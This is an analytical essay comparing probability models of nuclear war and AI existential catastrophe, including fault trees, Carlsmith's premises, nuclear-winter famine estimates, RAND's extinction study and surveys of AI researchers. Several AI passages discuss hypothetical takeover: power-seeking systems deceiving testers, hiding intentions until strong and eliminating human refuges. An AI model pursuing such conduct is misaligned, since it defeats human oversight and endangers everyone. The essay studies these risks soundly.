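Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, modelled a different route, in which American or Russian leaders mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch what they believe is a counterattack. They used a fault tree, a diagram with the disaster at the top and its possible causes underneath. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins causes that must all occur.

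The main branch follows the American warning system:

1. A satellite or radar detects something that might be a missile, and officers hold a Missile Display Conference. They held between 43 and 255 of these a year from 1977 to 1983.
2. If a different kind of sensor confirms the signal, they hold a Threat Assessment Conference. This happened twice a year in three of those seven years and never in the other four.
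3. If the officers are confident that the attack is real, they bring the president into a Missile Attack Conference. There is no known American case, but the Norwegian rocket alert of 1995 was roughly the Russian equivalent.
4. The leader orders a launch before the supposed missiles arrive. This has never happened.

During a crisis, even a single unexplained signal might reach the leader. Another branch covers a terrorist nuclear explosion that one country mistakes for an attack by the other.

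Barrett and colleagues treated false alarms as a Poisson process, which means that they occur at random and independently of one another, at a constant average rate. If the rate is *x* a year, the chance of at least one event in *t* years is:

P = 1 - e^(-xt)

An AND gate multiplies the rate of an initial event by the probability of each further condition, and an OR gate adds the rates of the branches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is one serious alarm a year, one alarm in 50 reaches the president, and the president launches in one of every ten such cases. The rate of war from this branch is 1 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 a year. If another branch adds 0.001, the total is 0.003 a year, and the chance of war within ten years is 1 − e^(−0.003 × 10), or about 3%, where e is a constant, about 2.718.

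Hellman also uses a constant rate for the future, although he thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of all the risk in 66 years of deterrence. He keeps the rate constant because nobody knows when the next such month will come.

Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times, each time drawing every uncertain input at random from a range of values. In their June 2013 preprint, which they say differs significantly from the published version, the median result was 0.9% a year and the average was 2%. The middle 90% of results ran from 0.02% to 7%, a 350-fold range. About half the risk came from false alarms in calm periods. When they assumed that leaders would never launch in a calm period, the median fell to 0.3%.

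One of the most important inputs is the chance that a leader launches after a serious false alarm, and there is almost no data on it. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one alarm, the Norwegian rocket, that had made a leader consider an immediate nuclear response. They began by treating every launch probability from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, then adjusted for the absence of any launch so far. For a single alarm without a launch, this method gives an average probability of one in three. This is the rule of succession again, applied to one case instead of 81 years. The result reflects the shortage of cases and uses no information about Yeltsin or any other leader. If the true probability in calm periods were 1%, the risk from alarms in those periods would be about thirty times lower.

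The absence of such a war does little to test the model. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without one would be strong evidence only against a best estimate above 8% a year. They also noted that their median was close to Hellman's rough figure of 1% a year for war from all causes. This agreement gives the model little support, because they took the frequency of crises from Hellman, and one route to war should be less likely than all routes combined.

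The model is more useful for comparing precautions than for estimating the total risk. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to recognise a false alarm, and the median estimate of the risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%. A mistake about how readily leaders launch would affect both figures in roughly the same proportion, so the benefit of moving the submarines is less uncertain than the total risk.

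### A list of routes without a total

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, tried to cover every way a nuclear war could start. They found 14 scenarios in two main groups. In one group, a state knowingly strikes first after a conventional war, a proxy war or some other crisis escalates. In the other, a state strikes because it wrongly believes it is under nuclear attack. It might have been misled by a technical fault, a military exercise, or a real nuclear explosion caused by an accident or terrorists.

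Baum and colleagues also compiled 60 historical incidents, including the Second World War, the one case in which nuclear war happened. They declined to calculate a probability because it would have required "considerable guesswork". Calculating one would first require judging how close each incident came to war, which Tertrais and Chatham House disagree about.

Their search of earlier research found only a handful of models. One was from 1983, although Hellman's 2008 paper *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* said that no earlier risk analysis of deterrence existed.

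### Carlsmith's six premises about AI

The best-known step model of AI risk is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote while working at Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker. Carlsmith estimated the chance that by 2070 people will lose control of AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. The systems he considered can make and carry out plans, understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion.

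| Premise, assuming the earlier ones are true | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
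| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. He gave the premise about safe systems only 40% partly because he expected testing to reveal many problems before release. An AI could hide problems by deceiving its testers, but he thought this would require a fairly specific set of motives. One reason for a higher estimate is that developers select systems that perform well without directly controlling or understanding their goals. He also saw a large gap between $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the end of human control.

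The argument depends on instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals might all have reasons to seek power, because money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that the argument needs a strong version of this idea, which none of the leading defences establishes. Power could be useful to an AI that doesn't pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. A reader who accepts Thorstad's reply should assign lower probabilities to the premises about power-seeking.

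In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate premises. The large advances in AI since 2021 cannot fully explain the increase, because even if the first two premises were certain, the other four would give 9.9%. He must also have become more worried about a later premise, or about routes to disaster that the six premises don't cover.

The total is sensitive to its inputs. Raising both of the 40% premises to 80% increases it to 21%, while lowering both to 10% reduces it to 0.3%. Carlsmith's own low and high inputs gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

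Carlsmith's reviewers, listed in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021), also disagreed widely. The philosopher Christian Tarsney gave the same six premises probabilities of 55%, 80%, 50%, 40%, 50% and 80%, which multiply to 3.5%. He differed from Carlsmith by up to 25 percentage points on single premises, but the differences largely cancelled out. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, used only three steps, at 85%, 95% and 95%, and put the total above 77%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he called Carlsmith's 5% "much too low".

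### When judgement overrides the arithmetic

Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, published a step model in June 2025 in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2025). He went through 11 claims against AI doom and estimated how likely most of them were to be true. For example, he gave a 15% chance that AI better than humans at all significant mental tasks will not arrive by 2040, and a 20% chance that researchers can align a superintelligence.

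That version of the article has 30.63% from the steps and 2.76% as the final answer. In a follow-up, Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, gives the earlier figures as 37.5% and 3.38%. In both versions, he cut the result of the steps by multiplying it by three factors:

- 0.75, because earlier predictions of humanity's doom had failed.
- 0.2, because superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, gave much lower probabilities.
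- 0.6, because AI developers and government officials did not seem very worried.

The factors multiply to 0.09. A commenter on the article pointed out that the final answer would have been only 9% even if the steps had made doom certain. Robins also mistakenly multiplied the probability by what he called Bayes factors, when Bayes' rule multiplies the odds. A probability of 37.5% equals odds of 3 to 5, and multiplying those odds by 0.09 gives a probability of 5.1%, not 3.38%.

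By August 2026 his steps gave 42.22%. With the old factors, the answer would have been 3.8%, barely higher than before. But Robins no longer thought that failed doomsday prophecies were comparable to warnings from leading scientists, and he noted that developers and officials had since begun to express alarm. He dropped both of those factors. For the superforecasters, he now used a weighted average:

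0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

The 0.88% was the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI kills at least 10% of humanity by 2050, a different event from the one in Robins's model. He admitted that the 60% weight was largely arbitrary and that he could have made the adjustment on a logarithmic scale. Averaging the logarithms of the odds with the same weights would have given about 5%.

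Robins's estimate therefore rose fivefold mainly because he changed his mind about how much to trust other people. It also rose from 3% to 8% during a debate that Liron Shapira recorded in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*.

### Steps that depend on one another

People often find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps in a chain have happened, and Carlsmith warned that they may then treat the steps as more independent than they are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that AI is hard to control. If it is, each of three steps to disaster has an 80% chance of happening. Otherwise, each has a 10% chance. Each step then has an overall probability of 45%, and multiplying the three probabilities gives 9%. The correct answer is 26%, because the steps tend to happen together.

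A forecaster who multiplies the steps has to raise the later probabilities to get the right answer. If the first step happens, AI is probably hard to control, so the second step should get 72%. If that happens too, the third should get 79%. Multiplying these by the first step's 45% gives 26%.

Dependence between steps can also lower the risk, because one step can make the next less likely. If an AI system caused $1 trillion of damage, governments might ban similar systems and companies might withdraw them. Carlsmith gives the example of nuclear power, which countries such as the United States cut back after well-known accidents. He tried to allow for this effect when he gave only a 40% chance that the damage would grow into permanent disempowerment.

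The nuclear models have the same problem. Barrett and colleagues separated crises from calm periods because leaders are more likely to believe an alarm in a crisis. But they assumed that terrorists would not time an attack for a crisis, and they generally drew their uncertain inputs independently.

### Missing routes

A chain covers only the route its author thought of. Hellman's estimate leaves out Korea, Taiwan, Kashmir and other places where a nuclear war might start. Carlsmith's leaves out people who deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe, and AI systems that cause one without seeking power. He added perhaps one or two percentage points for power-seeking that did not fit his six premises, but called the amount "especially unprincipled".

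Listing more routes to disaster helps, but the list may still be incomplete. Johns Hopkins APL describes nuclear deterrence as a complex system, which can fail as a whole even if no single part has obviously failed. A fault tree that includes only failures of individual parts could miss a war that begins while every officer and machine is working as intended.

A model that leaves out routes to disaster makes the estimate too low, but the probabilities it gives to the steps it includes may be too high. Barrett and colleagues thought their own work likely had both errors. They probably overestimated some inputs, such as the chance of nuclear terrorism, and they left out many ways in which the system could fail. They could not say how far the errors cancelled out, so they advised readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular results.

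### Do long chains push the answer down?

Critics also object that multiplying many steps almost always produces a small number, because most people hesitate to call any uncertain claim 99% likely. If a forecaster gives each of ten steps a 90% probability, the product is 35%. At 80% each, it is 11%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, called this the multiple-stage fallacy.

The number of steps is partly the author's choice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides Carlsmith's argument slightly differently, adding the precondition that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Including this step at a probability of 90% would lower his result from 5.1% to 4.6%, but that would be a mistake if his premises already covered such awareness.

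Carlsmith accepted that the bias was possible and tried a shorter version of the argument. He assigned probabilities of 65% to the systems arriving, 35% to their being difficult to make safe and 20% to a resulting catastrophe. The product was again about 5%. This is only weak evidence that the six-premise version was unbiased, because he was used to thinking in those premises and deliberately kept his answers consistent.

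His two stronger replies were that a short chain can leave unstated some conditions that a longer one would list, and that some disasters do require many things to happen.

The same reluctance to give very high probabilities can also raise an estimate of doom. Suppose survival requires five separate things to go right, and a forecaster gives each a 90% chance. The chance of survival is then 59%, and the chance of disaster is 41%. The forecaster can check for this bias by estimating the probability of disaster and the probability of survival separately, each from its own chain of steps, and looking for the reason if they do not add up to 100%.

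### Which inputs rest on data

| Input | Evidence |
|---|---|
| **Nuclear war** | |
| Frequency of major crises | One crisis in 50 years |
| Frequency of false alarms | American counts from 1977 to 1983 |
| A crisis leads to nuclear use | Opinions of people involved in 1962 |
| A leader launches after a false alarm | One known alarm, no launch |
| Nuclear use becomes full-scale war | Judgement |
| **AI takeover** | |
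| Powerful planning systems are possible | Measured progress in AI, and forecasts |
| Companies have reasons to build them | Companies already sell AI agents |
| Safe systems are much harder to build | Tests and incidents with weaker systems, and theory |
| Unintended power-seeking causes $1 trillion of damage | No cases |
| The damage grows into permanent disempowerment | No cases |
| Permanent disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | A judgement about values |

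In both halves of the table, estimates for the early steps draw on some data, while those for the later steps depend mostly on judgement. The nuclear data are sparse and old. The American command has not released its counts of false alarms since the mid-1980s, so Barrett and colleagues had to assume that the rates from 1977 to 1983 still applied 30 years later. Even so, leaders have faced a nuclear crisis and a serious false alarm, while the later AI steps have no precedent.

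The evidence about AI is growing faster than the evidence about nuclear war. Each new model lets researchers measure what AI can do and whether it behaves as its developers intended, which bears on Carlsmith's first three premises. The incidents of 2026 are also relevant to these premises, although they involved much weaker systems than the ones in his argument. Researchers learn more about how often nuclear crises end in war mainly when another crisis occurs.

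## Would everyone die? Models of the consequences

Hellman's chain stops at full-scale nuclear war, and the fault tree of Barrett and colleagues stops at the launch. Getting from there to extinction takes one more multiplication:

P(extinction) = P(war) × P(extinction, if war)

Suppose the chance of a large nuclear war is 1% a year. If one such war in a hundred would end humanity, the chance of extinction over a century is about 1%. If only one in a million would, that chance falls to about one in a million. Two people who agree on how likely war is can therefore still differ 10,000-fold on how likely extinction is.

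### From burning cities to famine

In the gravest estimates, most of the dead are people who starve far from any explosion. The chain of causes has five links:

1. Heat and blast start fires in cities. Where there is enough to burn, the fires may merge into a firestorm, which drives a strong column of hot air upwards.
2. The column carries soot into the sky. Rain soon washes out the soot in the lower atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years.
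3. The soot blocks sunlight, and the land cools.
4. Harvests fail.
5. Countries that normally export food keep it, and people in other countries go hungry.

Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and nine colleagues estimated the last three links in 2022. They simulated the climate with six different amounts of soot, then used the resulting weather in models of sea fishing and four crops (maize, rice, soybeans and wheat). They assumed that people would eat all stored food in the first year and that international food trade would stop. They then calculated how many people each country could keep alive on 1,911 kilocalories a day if everyone else got nothing.

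| Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | Weapons used on cities | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 (larger) | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 (larger still) | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

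The first five rows describe wars between India and Pakistan, and the last row describes a war between Russia and the United States with its allies. In the last war, farmland cools by almost 15°C at worst, and crops yield about 90% fewer calories in the third and fourth years. Even the 7% loss in the smallest war would be larger than any since United Nations records began in 1961.

Xia's team used the 2010 population of 6.7 billion. On that basis, every war in the table except the smallest would be a global catastrophe, but none would cause human extinction. The largest would leave enough food for about 1.4 billion people.

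These totals depend heavily on what people do. If the world shared its food equally, wasted none and ate all the grain it now feeds to animals, there would be enough for everyone even after a war that produced 47 million tonnes of soot, which could otherwise starve 2.5 billion people. Nobody expects such sharing after a nuclear war, but farmers could also lower the death toll by switching to hardier crops, which the model leaves out. It also leaves out factors that would raise the toll, including shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination and stronger ultraviolet light.

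### How much soot would rise

Scientists disagree most openly about the amount of soot, which Xia's team took as given. In *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (2007), Alan Robock, also at Rutgers, and his colleagues modelled a war in which India and Pakistan each drop 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs. They found significant cooling that lasted for years, because sunlight heated the smoke and lifted it high into the stratosphere.

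Scientists at Los Alamos, an American laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, later simulated the same war, from the fireballs to the effects on climate. Their study, *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner and colleagues, 2018), found only small, brief temperature changes, mostly around the Arctic, even though the simulated fires burned a lot of material. According to Mother Jones' *Even a Small Nuclear War Could Trigger a Global Apocalypse* (2019), the fires put about 4 million tons of carbon into the air, compared with up to 5 million in the earlier work, but the carbon didn't stay there.

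Robock's group replied that the Los Alamos team had assumed too little fuel and too much wind, had stopped the simulation too early, and had ignored the heat that clouds release as they form, which would lift the smoke higher. Robock also objected that the team had modelled a suburb instead of a city. In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.*, the Los Alamos scientists said that they had now tested a range of fuel loads and that their wind, at 2.4 metres per second, was light enough for a firestorm. They conceded that the effect of heat from clouds needed more study.

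In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, a third team simulated individual smoke plumes and fed the soot into a climate model. According to ZME Science, they found that the world would cool by 1 to 1.5°C if dense city centres burned and hardly at all if suburbs did. The first two groups may therefore each be roughly right about the place they modelled. Surveys of what real cities contain could settle much of the disagreement.

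In *Nuclear winter responses to nuclear war between the United States and Russia*, Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues (2019) added 150 million tonnes of soot to the atmosphere in two climate models, and both simulated more than 8°C of cooling. This is good evidence about the effects of that much soot, but not that a war would put that much into the atmosphere, because the amount was an input to the models.

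Congress asked the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, to review the subject, and they published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* in 2025. The committee did no modelling of its own, and its remit excluded radioactive fallout. It judged that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well but understand much less about how leaders would use the weapons, how cities would burn, and how ecosystems and societies would respond. It concluded that these gaps prevent anyone from giving precise consequences for any particular war. The committee's largest scenario had 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the 4,400 in the scenario Xia used to estimate 5.3 billion deaths.

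The committee largely avoided taking sides. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to predict severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. Ross suspects that the laboratories have an interest in the answer, since a first strike makes less sense if its smoke would starve the attacker. That is a reason to check their work closely, but it doesn't show which fire model is correct. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

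### Why most authors expect survivors

Brian Toon, who worked on several of these studies, accepts that nearly everyone might die. CISAC's notice for his October 2026 lecture, *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), suggests that explosions could kill hundreds of millions, and that environmental damage and social breakdown could kill ten times as many, "approaching the population of the planet".

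There are specific reasons to expect that some people would survive even a nuclear war that came close to causing extinction. Most of the likely targets are in the northern hemisphere, where the cooling would also be worst. In Xia's model, wheat, Australia's main crop, grows about as well as before or better in the largest war, and New Zealand suffers less than most countries. Both countries would probably have to cope with refugees.

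Sharing food unequally would help humanity survive the largest war, even though it kills many people in the smaller ones. With 150 million tonnes of soot, dividing the world's food equally would give each person less than a resting body needs, so everyone would eventually starve. If some countries kept their harvests for themselves, their people would live.

The food models leave out some dangers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange could bring down water and power systems far from the explosions and overwhelm governments when people most needed them. An Australian farmer with a good wheat crop would still need diesel and spare parts. But such a breakdown would cause extinction only if it reached every inhabited place and lasted for years. Luke Oman, a climate scientist who has worked with Robock, guessed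 that the risk of extinction would be only one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 even with 150 million tonnes of soot.

### One in 1,000 or one in 18 million

The philosopher Toby Ord, in his book *The Precipice*, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about one in 1,000 over a century. Vasco Grilo, who has worked as a contractor for a charity that studies how to feed people after such disasters, thinks this far too high. He multiplied three numbers to get an annual risk of extinction:

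1.31% × 4.22% × 0.0001% = 0.0000000553%

The first is the annual chance that someone detonates a nuclear weapon in war. Grilo derived it from a January 2024 estimate by forecasters on the website Metaculus, who put the chance of such a detonation before 2050 at 29%.

The second is the chance that the war then leaves the world unable to grow enough food. Grilo ran a simulation a million times, varying the number of weapons, the share aimed at cities and the soot from each. He gave equal weight to the soot results from Los Alamos and from Robock's camp, which differed nearly 70-fold after his adjustments. He set the danger line at 84 million tonnes of soot, assuming people would adapt about as well as if they shared food equally and wasted nothing.

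The third, one in a million, is the chance that such a famine kills everyone. It is based on how long a typical mammal species lasts, about a million years.

Grilo's result is one chance in 1.8 billion a year, or about one in 18 million over a century if the rate holds. (He then averaged it with a much lower figure from the death tolls of past wars, and ended at about one in 170 billion a year.) To see where he and Ord part, keep Grilo's first two numbers and change only the last:

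| Chance that the famine ends humanity | Result over a century |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million (Grilo) | 1 in 18 million |
| 1 in 10,000 (Oman's upper guess) | 1 in 180,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,800 |
| 1 in 55 | 1 in 1,000 (Ord's figure) |

The gap of about 18,000-fold comes mainly from disagreement about what happens to the survivors. The dispute over soot can't explain it, because even if every nuclear detonation led to a worldwide food shortage, Grilo's estimate would rise only 24-fold.

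Grilo's last number is the weakest of his three. A species that lasts a million years has about a one-in-a-million chance of dying out in an ordinary year, but the risk should be higher in a year when the world cannot feed itself. He answers that people are spread widely and would adapt, and that small groups have survived very harsh conditions. These are good reasons for a low number, but they don't show that it should be one in a million rather than one in 10,000. Grilo also grants that when a model gives a risk this small, most of the real risk may come from the chance that the model is wrong.

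Part of the gap comes from definitions, because Ord's figure includes collapses from which civilisation never recovers. A war could also do permanent harm by changing who holds power afterwards. The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested that its most important long-run effect might be on whether democracies or dictatorships go on to build advanced AI. Grilo doubts that a worldwide collapse is likely and expects people would recover from one. He also complains that whenever research lowers the estimate of a well-understood danger, people start arguing from one that nobody can measure.

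That complaint has some force, but it doesn't show that the harder-to-measure danger is small. Anyone who accepts Ord's figure along with Grilo's first two numbers must believe that about one in 55 famine-causing wars would permanently ruin humanity's future. That rate looks much too high for extinction alone. It is a defensible guess if it also covers unrecoverable collapse and lasting tyranny, though no model supports it.

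Ord and Grilo both consider AI the greater danger. Ord gave AI about a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the same century, 100 times his nuclear figure. Grilo guesses that the risk of extinction from AI is 0.001% a year, about 1.7 million times his final nuclear figure. Over a century, that is roughly one in 1,000, the same as Ord's estimate for nuclear war.

### Could AI kill everyone?

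In 2025, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American institute known for its work on Cold War nuclear strategy, tried to apply similar reasoning to AI. Michael Vermeer, who led the team of three, described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The researchers asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, scattered and adaptable.

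They examined three means:

- **Nuclear weapons.** Even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in existence, the team thought, some people would most likely survive. Fires in the most fuel-rich places would make less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all farmland.
- **Pathogens.** The team judged this a plausible route to extinction. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves.
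- **Changing the climate.** Faster warming from carbon dioxide would leave places to live, if only near the poles. But the team concluded that far stronger greenhouse gases, made on an industrial scale, could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

So the hypothesis held for nuclear weapons but seemed doubtful for the other two. Vermeer concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible. The AI would need to have extinction as a goal, control the physical systems involved, get people's help while hiding its purpose, and keep operating after society had collapsed. He thought someone might create such an AI, perhaps without meaning to. RAND did not estimate the probability of any of this.

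Arithmetic supports the claim that the last survivors are the hardest to reach. A disease that killed 99.99% of people alive today would leave more than 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000, a disaster would have to spare fewer than one person in 1.6 million.

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) assumed that AI had led to the killing of all or almost all humans, and classified the scenarios by who intended the killing: nobody, states, institutions such as companies, individuals, or the AI itself. Andrew Critch is an AI researcher at Berkeley. Jacob Tsimerman is a mathematician who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety (Gowers, 2026, *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*).

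Critch and Tsimerman's five classes cover every possible case by definition, because any killing is either intended by someone or not. The list would be just as complete if all five were impossible. They illustrate each class with a story but give no probabilities. The stories are useful for finding gaps in other people's lists. Vermeer, for example, wrote that none of RAND's scenarios could happen by accident, but in their first class nobody intends any deaths. Machines come to do nearly all the work and hold most of the political power, solar panels replace farmland because that pays better, and people run out of food. RAND's first requirement, an AI that sets out to cause extinction, doesn't apply there.

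### An enemy that adapts

The argument that some people would survive a nuclear war relies on refuges where they could still grow wheat. Where soot spreads does not depend on where those refuges are, but an AI trying to kill everyone could search for them and change its methods if one failed.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose 100 isolated communities outlive a disaster and each then has a 90% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all 100 disappear is about 0.003%. But if an enemy attacks five times, and each attack has a 90% chance of destroying each remaining community, the chance that none is left is 99.9%. This assumes that the enemy can keep its power stations and factories running throughout, and that the survivors never get better at hiding or fighting back. The result therefore depends heavily on RAND's fourth requirement,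 that the AI can carry on without people. Today's AI depends on people to run the grid and make the chips.

In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objected to RAND's approach, arguing that an AI would not start by killing everyone, because conquerors seldom do. When Germany bombed Rotterdam in 1940, about 1,150 people died and a country of nine million surrendered. An AI that had gained control this way could cause extinction later by any method, however slow.

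This is a fair criticism of what RAND chose to study, though one reader answered that RAND had deliberately considered only methods of killing everyone. The Dutch example also gives some support to the other side, since the occupation ended after five years because other countries were still fighting. An AI would have to defeat everyone and stay in control, and the Observatory admits that calculations can do little to settle how plausible that is.

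Sceptics also expect that a first attack that killed millions would lead governments to shut down data centres and frightened communities to cut themselves off. This argument is strongest against a disaster with a visible beginning. It is weaker against an AI that hides its intentions until it is strong enough, and weaker still against the slow displacement Critch and Tsimerman describe, in which people protest only after they have lost the power to change anything.

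RAND's findings are therefore a better reason to lower an estimate of extinction than an estimate of existential catastrophe. Survivors of a nuclear war could start to rebuild, but survivors of an AI takeover would share the planet with the AI that had defeated them. The AI specialists' figures of 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction imply that one AI catastrophe in four would kill everyone. Some of the others might still leave the survivors permanently unable to recover.

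## What AI researchers and nuclear specialists say in surveys

Most of the estimates so far come from one person or a small team. Surveys collect the judgement of many people, so they can show how widely opinions differ and whether one author's number is unusual. But agreement doesn't make a number accurate, and the results depend heavily on who answers and on the exact question.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

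*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in October 2023. The team identified about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and reached 18,459 of them by email. They offered each person $50 and kept the invitation vague so that views on risk would not influence who took part. Of those reached, 2,778 (15%) replied.

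Nearly all respondents answered a general question about the long-run effects of AI and one of three questions about extinction. The averages below come from the article and the 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, how likely is an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction? | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
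| How likely are future AI advances to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| How likely is this within the next 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| How likely is human inability to control future advanced AI to cause it? | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

The last three questions combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, so a headline that reports the answers as the chance that everyone dies overstates what the researchers said.

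### Why the median is 5% and the mean is 16%

The median is the middle answer when the answers are in order of size. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, so a few large answers can pull it up. Suppose seven researchers answer 0, 1, 2, 5, 15, 30 and 60%. Their median is 5% and their mean is about 16%, much like the real results for the broadest question. If the highest answer were 95% instead of 60%, the mean would rise to about 21% and the median would stay at 5%.

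The median describes what a typical researcher thinks, while the mean suits a reader who can't tell which researcher to believe and gives each an equal chance of being right. Someone who quotes the median of 5% and someone who quotes the mean of 16% may therefore both be describing the same survey correctly.

Respondents disagreed more than either number shows. The middle half of their answers spanned 19 percentage points. Fifty-five percent said that concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research, yet about half put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or higher.

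### What a change of wording does

The researchers gave a higher probability to a catastrophe from losing control of AI than to one from AI advances in general, although the first should be less likely because it is only one form of the second. Different people answered the two questions, but the smaller 2022 survey had the same pattern, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Perhaps people find an outcome easier to imagine when the question names a cause.

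The median doubled from 5% on the broad question to 10% on the question about control, but the mean rose by only a fifth. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% rose from 47% to 51%. Because people favour round numbers, that small shift was enough to double the median.

The question in the first row had the lowest mean, even though it assumes that machines already outperform people at everything, which should raise the estimate. Largely the same people answered this question and the extinction questions, so a difference between groups cannot explain the gap. One possible reason is that respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and the four outcomes other than extremely bad reminded them of ways things might turn out well.

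Wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of AI progress. The researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked about every occupation instead of every task, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI in two ways. Their estimates were lower by a factor of nearly a million when the question included the odds of other unlikely events as examples.

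### Who answers

Only 15% of the researchers invited responded, so the results could be biased. Grace and colleagues checked by comparing random samples of people who had and had not replied. Researchers in industry and those with at least 1,000 citations were less likely to take part. This probably matters little, because the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both industry and academia, and seniority made little difference. Only 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so people already deeply worried about AI did not dominate the sample.

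*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, whose three-step estimate of AI doom came to more than 77%, gave the talk, based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Of about 180 people, 89 answered the broad extinction question both before and after the event. Before the talk, the median answer among those 89 was already between 40 and 60%, about ten times the AI researchers' figure.

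Self-selection probably explains much of the gap, since people chose to spend an evening on a book with that title. But the question also differed, because it was conditional on AI companies proceeding largely unimpeded. People had to choose one of seven ranges instead of writing down a number, and only two of the ranges were below 20%, where most of the researchers' answers lay. The two surveys were also more than two years apart.

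Responses to another question are easier to compare because its wording did not change. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. Kestin and Soares compare this with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Two years of AI progress may explain some of the difference between the two Harvard groups, but probably not all 53 percentage points.

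After the event, the audience's median rose to between 60 and 80%. Among people who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The exit poll measured the effect of the talk as well as the audience's opinions, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

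Estimates also differ between professional groups. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) report polling several groups in 2012 and 2013 about the effects of AI that could do most human jobs. People at two conferences on human-level AI put the chance that it would lead to an existential catastrophe at 24% on average. Of the 100 most-cited AI authors, 29 replied, and their average was 8%.

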